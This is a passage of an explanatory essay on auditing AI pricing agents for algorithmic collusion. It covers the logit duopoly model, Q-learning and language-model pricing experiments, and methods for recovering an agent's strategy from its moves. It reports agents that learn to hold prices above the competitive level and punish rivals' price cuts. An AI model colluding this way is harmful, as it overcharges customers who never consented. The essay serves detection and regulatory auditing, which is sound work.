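# Inferring AI agents' decision rules from their behaviour to audit them for coordination

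## What does an audit for coordination look for?

Many firms now leave pricing to software. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms were helping to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, and by 2021 more than 130 companies were selling pricing programs. Other programs bid in auctions or trade securities. Older programs follow rules a programmer wrote, while newer ones are given a goal, usually profit, and learn by trial and error what to charge. When several learning programs compete in one market, prices can settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody told the programs to keep prices up and they exchange no messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, though they disagree about which cases qualify.

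Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in a policy article for *Science*, cite a study of German petrol stations that linked algorithmic pricing with a rise of 20 to 30 percent in the stations' markup over cost. The researchers had to infer from other data when each station had switched to algorithmic pricing. Field studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the higher prices, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic collusion*. The stations' programs may have been jointly keeping prices high, or each may have mistakenly set its prices too high on its own.

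An audit for coordination tries to find out whether agents are coordinating, meaning that their decision rules depend on one another in a way that raises their joint gain, with or without communication. A decision rule (also called a policy or a strategy) is a mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does next. "If my rival cut its price last week, cut mine by as much" is a decision rule, and so is "charge 1.81 whatever happens". Auditors can usually see the prices, but it is much harder for them to work out the rules that produced them.

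### A market with two firms

One small model turns up again and again in this literature. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it for the best-known experiment in the field, and several later studies have kept its numbers. Two firms sell similar products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, having seen the prices of the period before. Each customer buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing, and the share of customers who choose firm $i$ follows what economists call logit demand:

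$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}, \qquad \pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $\pi_i$ is its profit for the period and $c = 1$ is the cost of one unit. The quality of the products is $a = 2$, and the appeal of buying nothing is $a_0 = 0$. The parameter $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When $\mu$ is small, even a small price difference leads nearly all customers to buy from the cheaper firm.

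Suppose both firms charge 1.81. By the formulas, each sells to about 41 percent of customers and earns 0.328 per period. If its rival stayed at 1.81, a firm would earn the most this period by charging about 1.62, which is called its best response. Its share would rise to about 60 percent and its profit to 0.368, while the rival's profit would drop to 0.223. If both firms keep choosing their best response to the other's last price, they go from 1.81 to 1.62, then to 1.54, 1.50 and 1.48, and settle at about 1.47. This is the Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single period. Each firm earns 0.223 there.

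A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. That price is about 1.93 for each product, earning a profit of 0.337 on each. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

Researchers place an outcome between the two benchmarks with a collusion index. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compute it from prices and give the benchmarks to three decimals, so that for a common price of 1.81

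$$\frac{p - p^N}{p^M - p^N} = \frac{1.81 - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473} \approx 0.75$$

Zero means the Nash price and one means the monopoly price. Other studies use profits in the formula instead of prices. At a price of 1.81, the profit-based index is 0.92, because profit barely changes as the price nears the monopoly level. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports a profit-based index of 0.70 for a price halfway between the benchmarks. Readers who don't know which kind of index a study uses can easily misjudge how high the prices were.

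### What happened when Q-learning agents played it

Calvano and colleagues let programs play this game that knew nothing about it. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards. In this case the table has a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged last period (15 possible prices each, so 225 rows) and a column for each price the agent could charge next. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future profit from charging $a$ after the price pair $s$, with later profits counting for less. After each period the agent corrects the one entry it has just used:

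$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The bracket adds the profit just earned to the best total the agent now expects from the new situation $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor $\delta$, 0.95 in the main experiments, sets how much next period's profit is worth today. An agent with $\delta = 0$ is myopic. It counts only current profit, so neither the later benefits of punishing another agent nor the threat of being punished affects its choices. At first the agents choose prices at random, and over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest entry. At the end, each table is a complete decision rule, in which the agent looks up last period's prices and charges the price with the highest entry.

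The agents settled on prices that were almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. The profit-based index was between 70 and 90 percent across all learning settings. It was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Nobody had instructed the agents to collude, and they had no way to communicate. They typically needed about 850,000 periods of practice with mid-range learning settings, and Calvano and colleagues left open what that time scale means for real markets.

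Later experiments have found price levels similar to the 2020 result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs and found a mean price-based index of 0.668. This is lower than the original figure because it measures prices rather than profits. A common price at that level (about 1.78) gives a profit-based index of roughly 0.87, which agrees with the original experiment. The result also doesn't depend on lookup tables. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports supracompetitive profits for soft actor-critic agents, which use a newer learning method and choose prices from a continuous range. Researchers still disagree about why prices stay high.

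### Two definitions of collusion

Some researchers define collusion by its outcome. Bichler and colleagues, following earlier work, define algorithmic collusion as a persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without anyone having designed them to do so. This definition focuses on the outcome because customers are affected by the price they pay, whatever rule set it. Bichler and colleagues quote the statement that "harm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices". The outcome is also easy to measure in a simulation, since the experimenter knows cost and demand and can calculate both benchmarks.

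The other camp defines collusion by strategy. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines firms as colluding when their strategies contain a reward–punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing from it. Punishment, or enforcement, means a response that makes the departure unprofitable. Economists call it tacit collusion when agents keep prices high in this way without communication or agreement. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) uses both ideas, with "collusive outcomes" referring to high prices and "collusion" to the scheme.

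Calvano and colleagues side with Harrington, arguing that how long a high price lasts depends on why agents charge it. An agent that charges a high price because it has failed to notice a better one is losing profit, and its owner will probably replace it before long. A high price can last if each agent is right to keep it, given how the other would react. Tran and Yu (2026) add in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy than prices that stay high because agents misread their market. The outcome definition is also harder to apply outside a simulation, because estimating the competitive price requires knowledge of costs and demand, which are hard to observe and harder to measure precisely. The *Science* article gives this as the reason courts do not use the competitive price as their benchmark.

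However, the strategy definition can clear agents that do lasting harm. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can hold a high price through what it calls naive collusion, a pair of rules with no punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) challenges the assumption that prices must be competitive when an agent makes no threats and optimises successfully. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls the definition of collusion a topic of debate and distinguishes at least three related phenomena under the one name. Some researchers mix the approaches. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for example, defines collusion by payoffs above the Nash level at a third party's expense, but aims its remedy at the punishment structure.

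The outcome may well be the right thing to measure for someone worried about overcharged customers, but it doesn't establish whether the agents are coordinating. In a made-up example, two pairs of agents play the pricing game. In the first pair, each agent always charges 1.81. In the second, each agent charges 1.81 if the two prices matched last period and 1.47 if they didn't.

If undisturbed, both pairs charge 1.81 in every period. Their behavioural records (the logged actions and any market conditions logged with them) are identical, and both have an index of 0.75. The pairs differ in what happens after one agent cuts its price to 1.62 for one period. In the first pair, the cut earns that agent an extra 0.04 and has no later effect, so the agent could repeat it every period. In the second pair, the cut also earns an extra 0.04, but both agents charge 1.47 in the next period, and the agent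 that cut its price makes 0.223 instead of 0.328. After discounting, that loss is about 0.10, more than twice the gain, so the second pair enforces its price, unlike the first.

The pairs differ only in off-path behaviour, meaning what an agent would do in situations that did not arise in the record. The record doesn't show successful enforcement, because if the threat of a price war deters everyone from cutting prices, the war never happens. In a human cartel, the plan for that war exists only in employees' heads, but an auditor can in principle test how a program would respond to a price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore proposed in *Science* that competition policy, which has relied on evidence of communication between people, should turn to the pricing rules of algorithms.

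A low price can also be misleading. If the second pair had a harsher rule that kept both agents at 1.47 permanently after one mismatch, their record after a single slip would look perfectly competitive. Eschenbaum and Meylahn examined every equilibrium of a three-price version of the game and found 28 whose main outcome was the Nash price. In 27 of them, the rules also included a collusive price, protected by the threat of the same kind of permanent punishment.

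### High prices with an innocent cause

An auditor who finds a high price has to consider that nobody may be enforcing it. One common cause is faulty learning. In their 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues gave two agents a simpler market, with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. The agents had no memory of past prices, so neither could punish the other. When they explored at random, they learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest price on their grid above cost. Prices stayed much higher when the experimenters started the agents with tables of profit estimates that were far too high. An agent with such a table tries a price, earns less than estimated, lowers that one entry and moves on to another price that still looks good. It stops exploring once its estimates have fallen to the profits it actually earns, and by then it can have missed the gain from undercutting.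 The 2023 study calls such high prices spurious collusion, and calls enforced high prices genuine collusion.

How often this happens depends on the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues tested bandits, simple learning algorithms that track only how well each of their own prices has paid. Most ended at or near the Nash price. The exception was a method called UCB, which kept prices above that level only when all sellers ran the same version of it. When the researchers mixed different algorithms in one market, prices fell quickly to the Nash level. Faulty learning could therefore explain a high price, but it is a less convincing explanation when sellers use different algorithms.

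Some agents do not respond to the market at all. Tran and Yu trained a small language model to set prices against copies of itself, and it learned to charge cost plus half a unit. In the standard game, that gives a price of 1.50 and an index of 0.06, which looks like healthy competition. When they multiplied all amounts of money by ten, the agent still added half a unit, now to a cost of 10, and its index fell to −0.94. The same rule would have looked like collusion in a market where the Nash price was 1.20.

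Firms can also arrive at high prices by misreading demand. Suppose two firms' prices have always moved together, perhaps because both follow the same supplier's costs, and each firm estimates its own demand without looking at its rival's price. In one firm's data, a price rise from 1.50 to 1.80 cut its share of customers only from 47 percent to 41, because its rival's price rose too. Had it raised its price alone, its share would have dropped to 21 percent. The firm concludes that its customers hardly care about price and calculates that its best price is 1.93. Its rival makes the same mistake, so both charge the monopoly price, though neither took the other into account. Calvano and colleagues cite work from 2015 on this effect, called "collusion by mistake", in the revenue management systems that airlines and hotels use to set fares and rates.

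### What an auditor can get hold of

How closely an auditor can infer an agent's decision rule depends on the auditor's access. Eschenbaum and Meylahn distinguish low-, intermediate- and high-information regimes. Tran and Yu's experiments suggest another level between intermediate and high.

An auditor who has only a record of actions sees only what the agents did in the situations that arose. Even in those situations, it is hard to distinguish strategy from changes in demand or cost, since a fall in either can lower prices in a way that looks like a price war. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) nevertheless proposes a test that uses this kind of data.

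If the auditor can query a frozen policy, a decision rule with its learning switched off, it can see what the agent would charge in any situation it describes. For the two made-up pairs, it would be enough to ask what the agent charges after prices of 1.62 and 1.81. A Q-learning agent from the standard game has only 225 possible situations, so the auditor can learn its whole rule with 225 queries.

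Language-model agents are harder to query this way, because their next price can depend on a long history and on notes they have written to themselves. An auditor can instead copy the whole market, change only one agent's action in the copy, and re-run it to see how the other agents respond over the following periods. Tran and Yu copy the agents' histories, notes and future random draws, so any difference between the two runs should come from the changed action, apart from some noise in how the models run.

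With the full code and training data, an auditor can see how the rule came about, including what its designers told the agent to pursue, and can retrain the agent under other conditions. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that these may be difficult to obtain and interpret. Regulation determines what an authority can demand, and firms have an interest in keeping their software and data confidential. Firms typically do not disclose how their pricing programs work, so an outsider often has to start from the record of the programs' behaviour.

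## How is an agent's strategy recovered from a record of its moves?

Most methods for recovering a decision rule from a record of moves come from experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They try to identify the rule itself, not the goal behind it. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round, which amounts to the pricing game with only two prices. Suppose the firms in the standard market can charge either 1.81 or 1.62. As before, each earns 0.328 if both charge 1.81. If only one cuts to 1.62, it earns 0.368 and its rival earns about 0.22. If both cut, each earns about 0.28. A firm therefore earns more by cutting whatever its rival does, but both earn more if neither cuts than if both do. Keeping the high price is cooperation (C) and cutting it is defection (D).

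### Fitting a menu of strategies

Experimental economists mostly use the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher draws up a menu of strategies the players might be following and calculates how well each one fits their moves. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a menu of six:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
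- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for good.
- T2 responds to a defection with two rounds of defection, then cooperates again.
- Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects if they didn't. The made-up agents that charged 1.81 after matching prices and 1.47 after a mismatch were following a version of this strategy.

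Players make mistakes, so the method includes an error rate $\gamma$. In each round, a player following strategy $k$ makes the move that $k$ prescribes with probability $1-\gamma$ and the other move with probability $\gamma$. The likelihood of a record is the product of these probabilities over its rounds.

Take a game of five rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | C | D | C | C |
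| Agent's move | C | C | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat predicts | C | C | C | D | C |
| Grim trigger predicts | C | C | C | D | D |

Tit-for-tat predicts all five moves correctly and grim trigger predicts four. With an error rate of 10 percent, the likelihoods are $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and $0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.066$, so the record is nine times as likely under tit-for-tat. All of this evidence comes from round 5, when the agent resumed cooperating.

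If these were the only two candidates, and equally likely beforehand, the auditor would now give tit-for-tat a probability of 90 percent. Starting from equal odds on all six candidates, the auditor would give it 69 percent, because three others fit the record as well as grim trigger does. T2 and win-stay-lose-shift make exactly the same predictions as grim trigger here, and always cooperate also gets four moves right, missing round 4 instead of round 5.

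An experiment has many players, who may follow different strategies. The method therefore estimates the share $\pi_k$ of players following each strategy, together with the error rate, by maximising

$$\sum_i \ln\left(\sum_k \pi_k \prod_t (1-\gamma)^{I_{it}^k}\,\gamma^{\,1-I_{it}^k}\right)$$

Here $I_{it}^k$ is 1 if player $i$'s move in round $t$ is the one strategy $k$ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They describe the group, so an auditor interested in one agent still has to do a calculation like the one in the example. The estimated error rate is useful as a warning, because at 50 percent the menu would explain the moves no better than coin flips.

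### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven prisoner's dilemma games each, 180 of them against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and 54 against another person. After every round the game continued with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. Some of the people facing the AI could not chat with it, some chatted once before each game, and some chatted before every round. Those facing a person chatted before every round. The researchers estimated strategies for the AI as well as for the people (all figures are percentages):

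| Player | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | T2 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People facing the AI, no chat | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| People facing the AI, one chat | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 | 9.0 |
| People facing the AI, chat every round | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 10.0 |
| People facing people, chat every round | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 9.2 |
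| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat | 0 | 5 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 0 | 23 | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

Without chat, the estimate for GPT-5.2 is almost entirely tit-for-tat. With one chat before the game, it splits nearly evenly between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The same version of the model played in every condition, and it opened by cooperating in about nine in ten games or more in each. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference between the estimates to the model's human partners, who defected often when they couldn't chat and so gave it many defections to respond to.

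Until someone defects, five of the six strategies prescribe the same move. Only rounds after a defection help distinguish them, and these made up 46.5 percent of rounds without chat but only about 16 percent when people could chat with the AI. This weakens the evidence for one of the study's main findings, that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The drop in tit-for-tat is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The rise in unconditional cooperation from 15 to 40 percent is less certain (p = 0.062), and some of those people may have been willing to punish a defection but never faced one. Anwar and Georgalos describe the shares as play consistent with a strategy.

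Even the 90 percent figure for tit-for-tat needs careful interpretation. Without chat, GPT-5.2 responded to a defection with 2.4 rounds of defection on average, and in roughly 60 percent of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. Grim trigger would produce defection to the end of the game, but so would tit-for-tat against a partner who keeps defecting.

The chats provide a partial check on the estimates. GPT-5.2 stated a reciprocal or trigger rule in 98 percent of its relevant messages, which fits the combined 90 percent share that the method assigned to tit-for-tat and grim trigger in the single-chat condition. The match was worse for people who played other people. The method assigned tit-for-tat to 40 percent of them, but none of their messages described such a rule. Players' announcements are also a poor guide to off-path behaviour. In the games with an AI and a chat before every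 round, players who had threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat in only half the cases where a defection occurred.

Researchers have also applied the method to learning algorithms. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Kasberger, Martin and colleagues on Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that kept the same partner rarely used grim trigger. They sustained cooperation through win-stay-lose-shift and through win-shift-lose-shift, a cycling strategy that people rarely use. A menu of candidate strategies based on studies of people could easily have left out win-shift-lose-shift.

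### Training a classifier on synthetic play

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. The examples were games played by simple programs that each followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. Some programs played perfectly and others made errors 5 percent of the time. The researchers knew which strategy had produced each game, so they could label every example correctly. The most reliable classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. It correctly labelled about 94 percent of the games with errors.

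When applied to ten-round games between language-model agents, the method most often assigned the label "win-stay-lose-shift" to Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 percent) and GPT-4o (34.1 percent), and "always cooperate" to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 percent).

The 94 percent accuracy doesn't apply to these labels, because Huynh and colleagues measured it on games that came from one of the four strategies, and the classifier has no "none of these" option. To limit the problem, they kept only labels to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.9, but they don't report how much play this removed. Some wrong labels may also remain, because a neural network can assign a very high probability to a label even when the example is unlike anything in its training data.

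A follow-up by largely the same group deals with this much better. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five newer models played against a copy of itself. Before using a classifier, they checked whether each agent's moves exactly matched any of the four strategies. The classifier chose between strategies when several matched, and decided alone only when none did.

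Most games fitted none of the four strategies. Of the tit-for-tat labels, 94.6 percent went to agents whose moves fitted none of the four, as did 97.1 percent of the win-stay-lose-shift labels. These are the two strategies on the list that punish, so nearly all the labels that would interest an auditor were guesses at the closest match. Han and colleagues therefore claim only that a model's moves resemble the labelled strategy, not that the model is running it.

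The share of records that matched exactly one strategy ranged from 54 to 72 percent for Qwen3 235B, depending on the size of the payoffs, but only from 4 to 18 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A record can also match several strategies at once, so a low share does not always mean unusual play. Grok 4.20's share was only 17 percent at the larger payoffs, but at the very largest it departed from the nearest strategy in an average of only 0.37 rounds out of ten, because it cooperated nearly all the time.

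Han and colleagues also measured how agents responded without using labels. Let $p_{CD}$ be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. Three differences then describe the agent's behaviour:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reciprocity} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{CC}+p_{DC})-(p_{CD}+p_{DD})\right]\\
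\text{persistence} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})\right]\\
\text{matching} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{CC}+p_{DD})-(p_{CD}+p_{DC})\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, and reciprocity was negative in Qwen3.

An agent with weak reciprocity may still punish. Win-stay-lose-shift, for example, has a reciprocity of 0, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. It cooperates after CC and DD and defects after CD and DC, so the effects of the partner's move cancel out. Only the matching measure detects this strategy. A test for reciprocity alone would have missed the made-up agents that enforced a price of 1.81 in this way.

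### Writing the rule as a program

A menu of candidate strategies or a classifier's training data can include only strategies that someone has already thought of. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) instead asked language models to write a program that behaves like the agent in the record. The models had to reconstruct 75 hidden programs, 15 in each of five games: BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Language models had written these programs for earlier tournaments, and the longest was 443 lines.

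The learner, also a language model, had five rounds to reconstruct each target. In each round it received records of 20 games between the target and other programs, compared the target's moves with those of its own draft, and revised the draft. It could also write as many as five opponents per round, which Rahmani and colleagues call probes, to push the target into situations that would reveal more about its rule. Unlike an auditor with access to a frozen policy, the learner couldn't place the target in whatever situation it chose.

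In BattleSnake, for example, snakes move around a grid looking for food and have to avoid collisions. GPT-5 found that the target snake once went up when a snake chasing food should have gone left. It then planned to examine positions where both moves led closer to food. It came to hypothesise that the target first ruled out unsafe moves, then headed for the nearest food, and preferred vertical moves in a tie.

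The researchers scored each draft by its action distance from the target, which is 0 when the two always make the same move and at most 1. Near misses count for something. In poker, a draft that bets 90 chips when the target bets 100 is closer than one that folds. They averaged the distance over games held back for testing and compared it with the distance $D_0$ of a simple starter program:

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

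$D_{\min}$ is the distance between the learner's best draft and the target. If the starter program is 0.50 away from the target and the best draft is 0.15 away, the learner has closed 70 percent of the initial distance.

On average, the twelve models closed between 34 percent (GPT-oss-120b) and 72 percent (GPT-5) of the gap. No model produced near-perfect copies of more than 7 of the 75 targets. Poker was the easiest game, while results in RobotRumble ranged from 5 to 72 percent. How well a target played was almost unrelated to how hard it was to reconstruct.

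These averages depend partly on the learner's tools. GPT-5.5's mean distance fell from 0.15 to 0.12 when the researchers replaced their basic setup with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and to 0.08 when they also let it reason for longer. However, the score counts only the best draft, and for 16 to 55 percent of targets, depending on the model, the final draft was worse than an earlier one. When the researchers ran Gemma 4 31B five times on the same targets, the ones it had difficulty with were much the same each time in poker and BattleSnake, but varied in Halite.

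The reconstructions did capture something useful about the targets. In four of the games, Rahmani and colleagues asked models to write programs to beat a target. These programs won more often when the models were given the reconstructed code than when they had only the rules of the game, and more often still when they were given the target's real code.

The researchers ran four models with and without probing. Probing cut the mean distance from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5, but made almost no difference on average for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B. In BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini did worse with probes (0.32) than without (0.21). Rahmani and colleagues attribute much of this to the quality of the probes. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares so that games would last longer and produce more varied situations, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often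 wrote one that stood still.

This seems encouraging for an auditor who has only a record, but the records in RevengeBench were unusually varied. In each round, the target faced 20 opponents drawn from a pool of 39 different programs. Two pricing agents that face only each other and have settled on a price produce a much less varied record, so probing could matter much more for them.

When the possible rules are known in advance, a likelihood calculation may identify an agent's rule better than a language model. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked them to identify each player's strategy from a known set. Extending the records from 100 rounds to 1,000 did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. Choosing the strategy with the highest likelihood, as in the five-round example,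 identified every player correctly at every record length.

Wang and colleagues asked some of the models to continue the games as well as identify the players. In 42 percent of the 282 cases where a model misidentified the strategy, its continuation still matched the true player's proportions of rock, paper and scissors to within two percentage points. Comparing how often an agent makes each move is therefore a poor test of whether someone has found its rule.

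### Repricing rules on Amazon

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) studies this problem on Amazon's marketplace, where many independent sellers use repricing software. A common rule is to undercut the cheapest rival by a small amount. Some sellers' programs also reset to a high price after a period of undercutting, and rivals that follow the undercutting rule may then raise their prices too. These rules are easier to recover than those behind a stable price, because each round of undercutting and resetting provides another example of how the programs respond to one another.

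### What a record leaves open

The most obvious difficulty is that the list of candidate rules may not include the true one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deterministic rule based only on the previous round consists of a first move and a response to each of four outcomes, so there are 32 such rules. A Q-learning agent in the standard pricing game chooses among 15 prices in each of 225 situations. There are too many possible rules to list, since $15^{225}$ is a number with 265 digits.

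Longer menus need more data. Anwar and Georgalos chose six strategies, although an earlier study had listed 24, partly because short games contain too little information to separate so many. The error rate can be low even when the agent's actual rule is missing from the menu. Suppose an agent ignores a single price cut and punishes only two in a row. If its rival has never cut its price twice in a row, "always cooperate" fits the record perfectly, and the auditor concludes that the agent never punishes.

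Adding the right rule to the menu would not solve this, because both rules fit the record equally well. A longer record would help only if it contained two cuts in a row. A reconstructed program can also match a pricing agent in every recorded period and still lack the agent's plan for a price war. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that action distance covers only the situations the target visited, and that rare situations may matter more than their number suggests. An auditor can wait for a revealing price cut to happen by accident or cause one with a deviation test.

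All three methods are also unreliable if the agent's rule changes during the record. Suppose a rival charges 1.81 for 100 periods. The agent charges 1.81 for the first 50, then learns that undercutting is more profitable and charges 1.62 for the rest. The agent has not punished its rival, because the rival never cut its price. But grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift both prescribe defection in every period after the agent's own first cut, so each predicts 99 of the 100 moves correctly. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" each predict only 50. An auditor who fits one strategy to the whole record would conclude that the agent follows a punishing rule.

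Splitting the record at period 50 would reveal the mistake, but fewer rules can be told apart using shorter records. It is also hard to choose which part of a learning agent's record to use. Q-learning agents try random prices early in training, so the early record contains many price cuts, but the agents' rules for responding to them are still changing. Once the rules have settled, there may be no more price cuts to show how the agents respond.

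## When is similar behaviour evidence of coordination?

An auditor who can't recover any single agent's rule can still compare the agents with one another. However, US courts treat two sellers' prices rising and falling together as weak evidence of coordination. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) describes how the Supreme Court raised the standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Plaintiffs must now show that an agreement is plausible before a court will hear the case and let them see the firms' private documents, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. Economists are also cautious, because prices can move together when something else affects them both.

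### Common causes

Suppose the two firms in the standard pricing market buy from the same wholesaler, and their unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10. The Nash price then rises from about 1.47 to 1.56, so two firms that compete as hard as the model allows will raise their prices at the same time and by the same amount. If only their cost changes, their prices will be perfectly correlated. A change in demand that affects both firms can also move their prices together.

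Pricing software can also make firms behave alike without coordination. Tran and Yu's small language model charged cost plus half a unit, so two copies of it would set identical prices for any two firms with the same cost, without either copy taking the other into account. Firms that forecast demand from the same data also tend to make the same mistakes on the same days.

Competitors may buy their software from the same company. Harrington (2024) notes that many German petrol stations adopted a program from a2i Systems. Sharing a program can be innocent, but Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, warn that a program drawing data from all its users could act as the hub of a cartel, coordinating firms that never contact each other. They count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords. The plaintiffs claim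 that landlords used it to coordinate on higher rents. Evidence that competitors use the same program doesn't settle such a case, because the program could set prices for each client separately or for all of them jointly.

### Agents built on the same model

Several recent experiments compare markets where all sellers use the same model with markets where they don't. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 set prices. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the demand function, and its prompt told it how far ahead to look when maximising profit. The researchers measured how far prices ended up above the Nash price:

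| Sellers | Price above Nash |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Larger (32B) and smaller (14B) language model | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent, still learning | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent, frozen | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

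Replacing one of the two language models with a Q-learning agent brought prices down a lot, which suggests that prices depend on whether sellers use the same kind of algorithm. But when all the sellers were copies of one model, prices ended anywhere from 0 to 36 percent above the Nash price, depending on the agents' instructions and how many there were. An auditor who knows only that the sellers share a model can therefore infer little about whether their prices are high.

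Keppo and colleagues measured price levels and whether prices settled, not how similar the agents' choices were. They also state that their experiments do not identify how the agents came to charge high prices.

Sellers running on different models can also settle on high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets that mixed four language models. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling, but markets that mixed the other three models settled as reliably as markets where every seller used the same one. One model held the price up while its partners charged a few cents less. The prices were high and close together, as they would be in a cartel, but once the market had settled, the model holding them up responded to a new undercut with a cut of its own only about one time in five.

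The type of algorithm also matters. Of the simple algorithms Bichler and colleagues tested, only UCB kept prices up against copies of itself, and it did so under all three demand models they tried.

An auditor with copies of the agents could run each copy in a separate market with the same costs and demand, then compare their prices. Agents that never meet can't respond to each other, so any similarity comes from the shared model, its instructions and the conditions they share. If the agents' prices in the real market are no more similar than these, their similarity is not evidence of coordination.

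### Do the losing bids follow costs?

Economists developed the classical tests for coordination in procurement auctions, where firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid wins. Members of a bidding ring decide beforehand which of them will win, and the others may submit phantom bids, deliberately high bids meant to look like competition. Competing firms don't see each other's bids until afterwards, so their bids should be unrelated once an auditor has accounted for everything the firms know about each other's costs.

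Porter and Zona proposed one of the earliest tests in 1993. As Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, describe it, the test compares two regressions. The first predicts who submits the lowest bid, and the second predicts the order of all the bids. In a standard version, the probability that firm $i$ is lowest is

$$\Pr(i \text{ is lowest}) = \frac{e^{x_i\beta}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\beta}}$$

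where $x_i$ contains the firm's observed cost characteristics, such as its distance from the site, and $\beta$ measures how much each one matters. For the full order, the researcher applies the same formula again to the bidders that remain after removing the lowest, and so on. The null hypothesis is that costs matter equally in both regressions:

$$H_0:\ \beta_{\text{lowest}} = \beta_{\text{order}}$$

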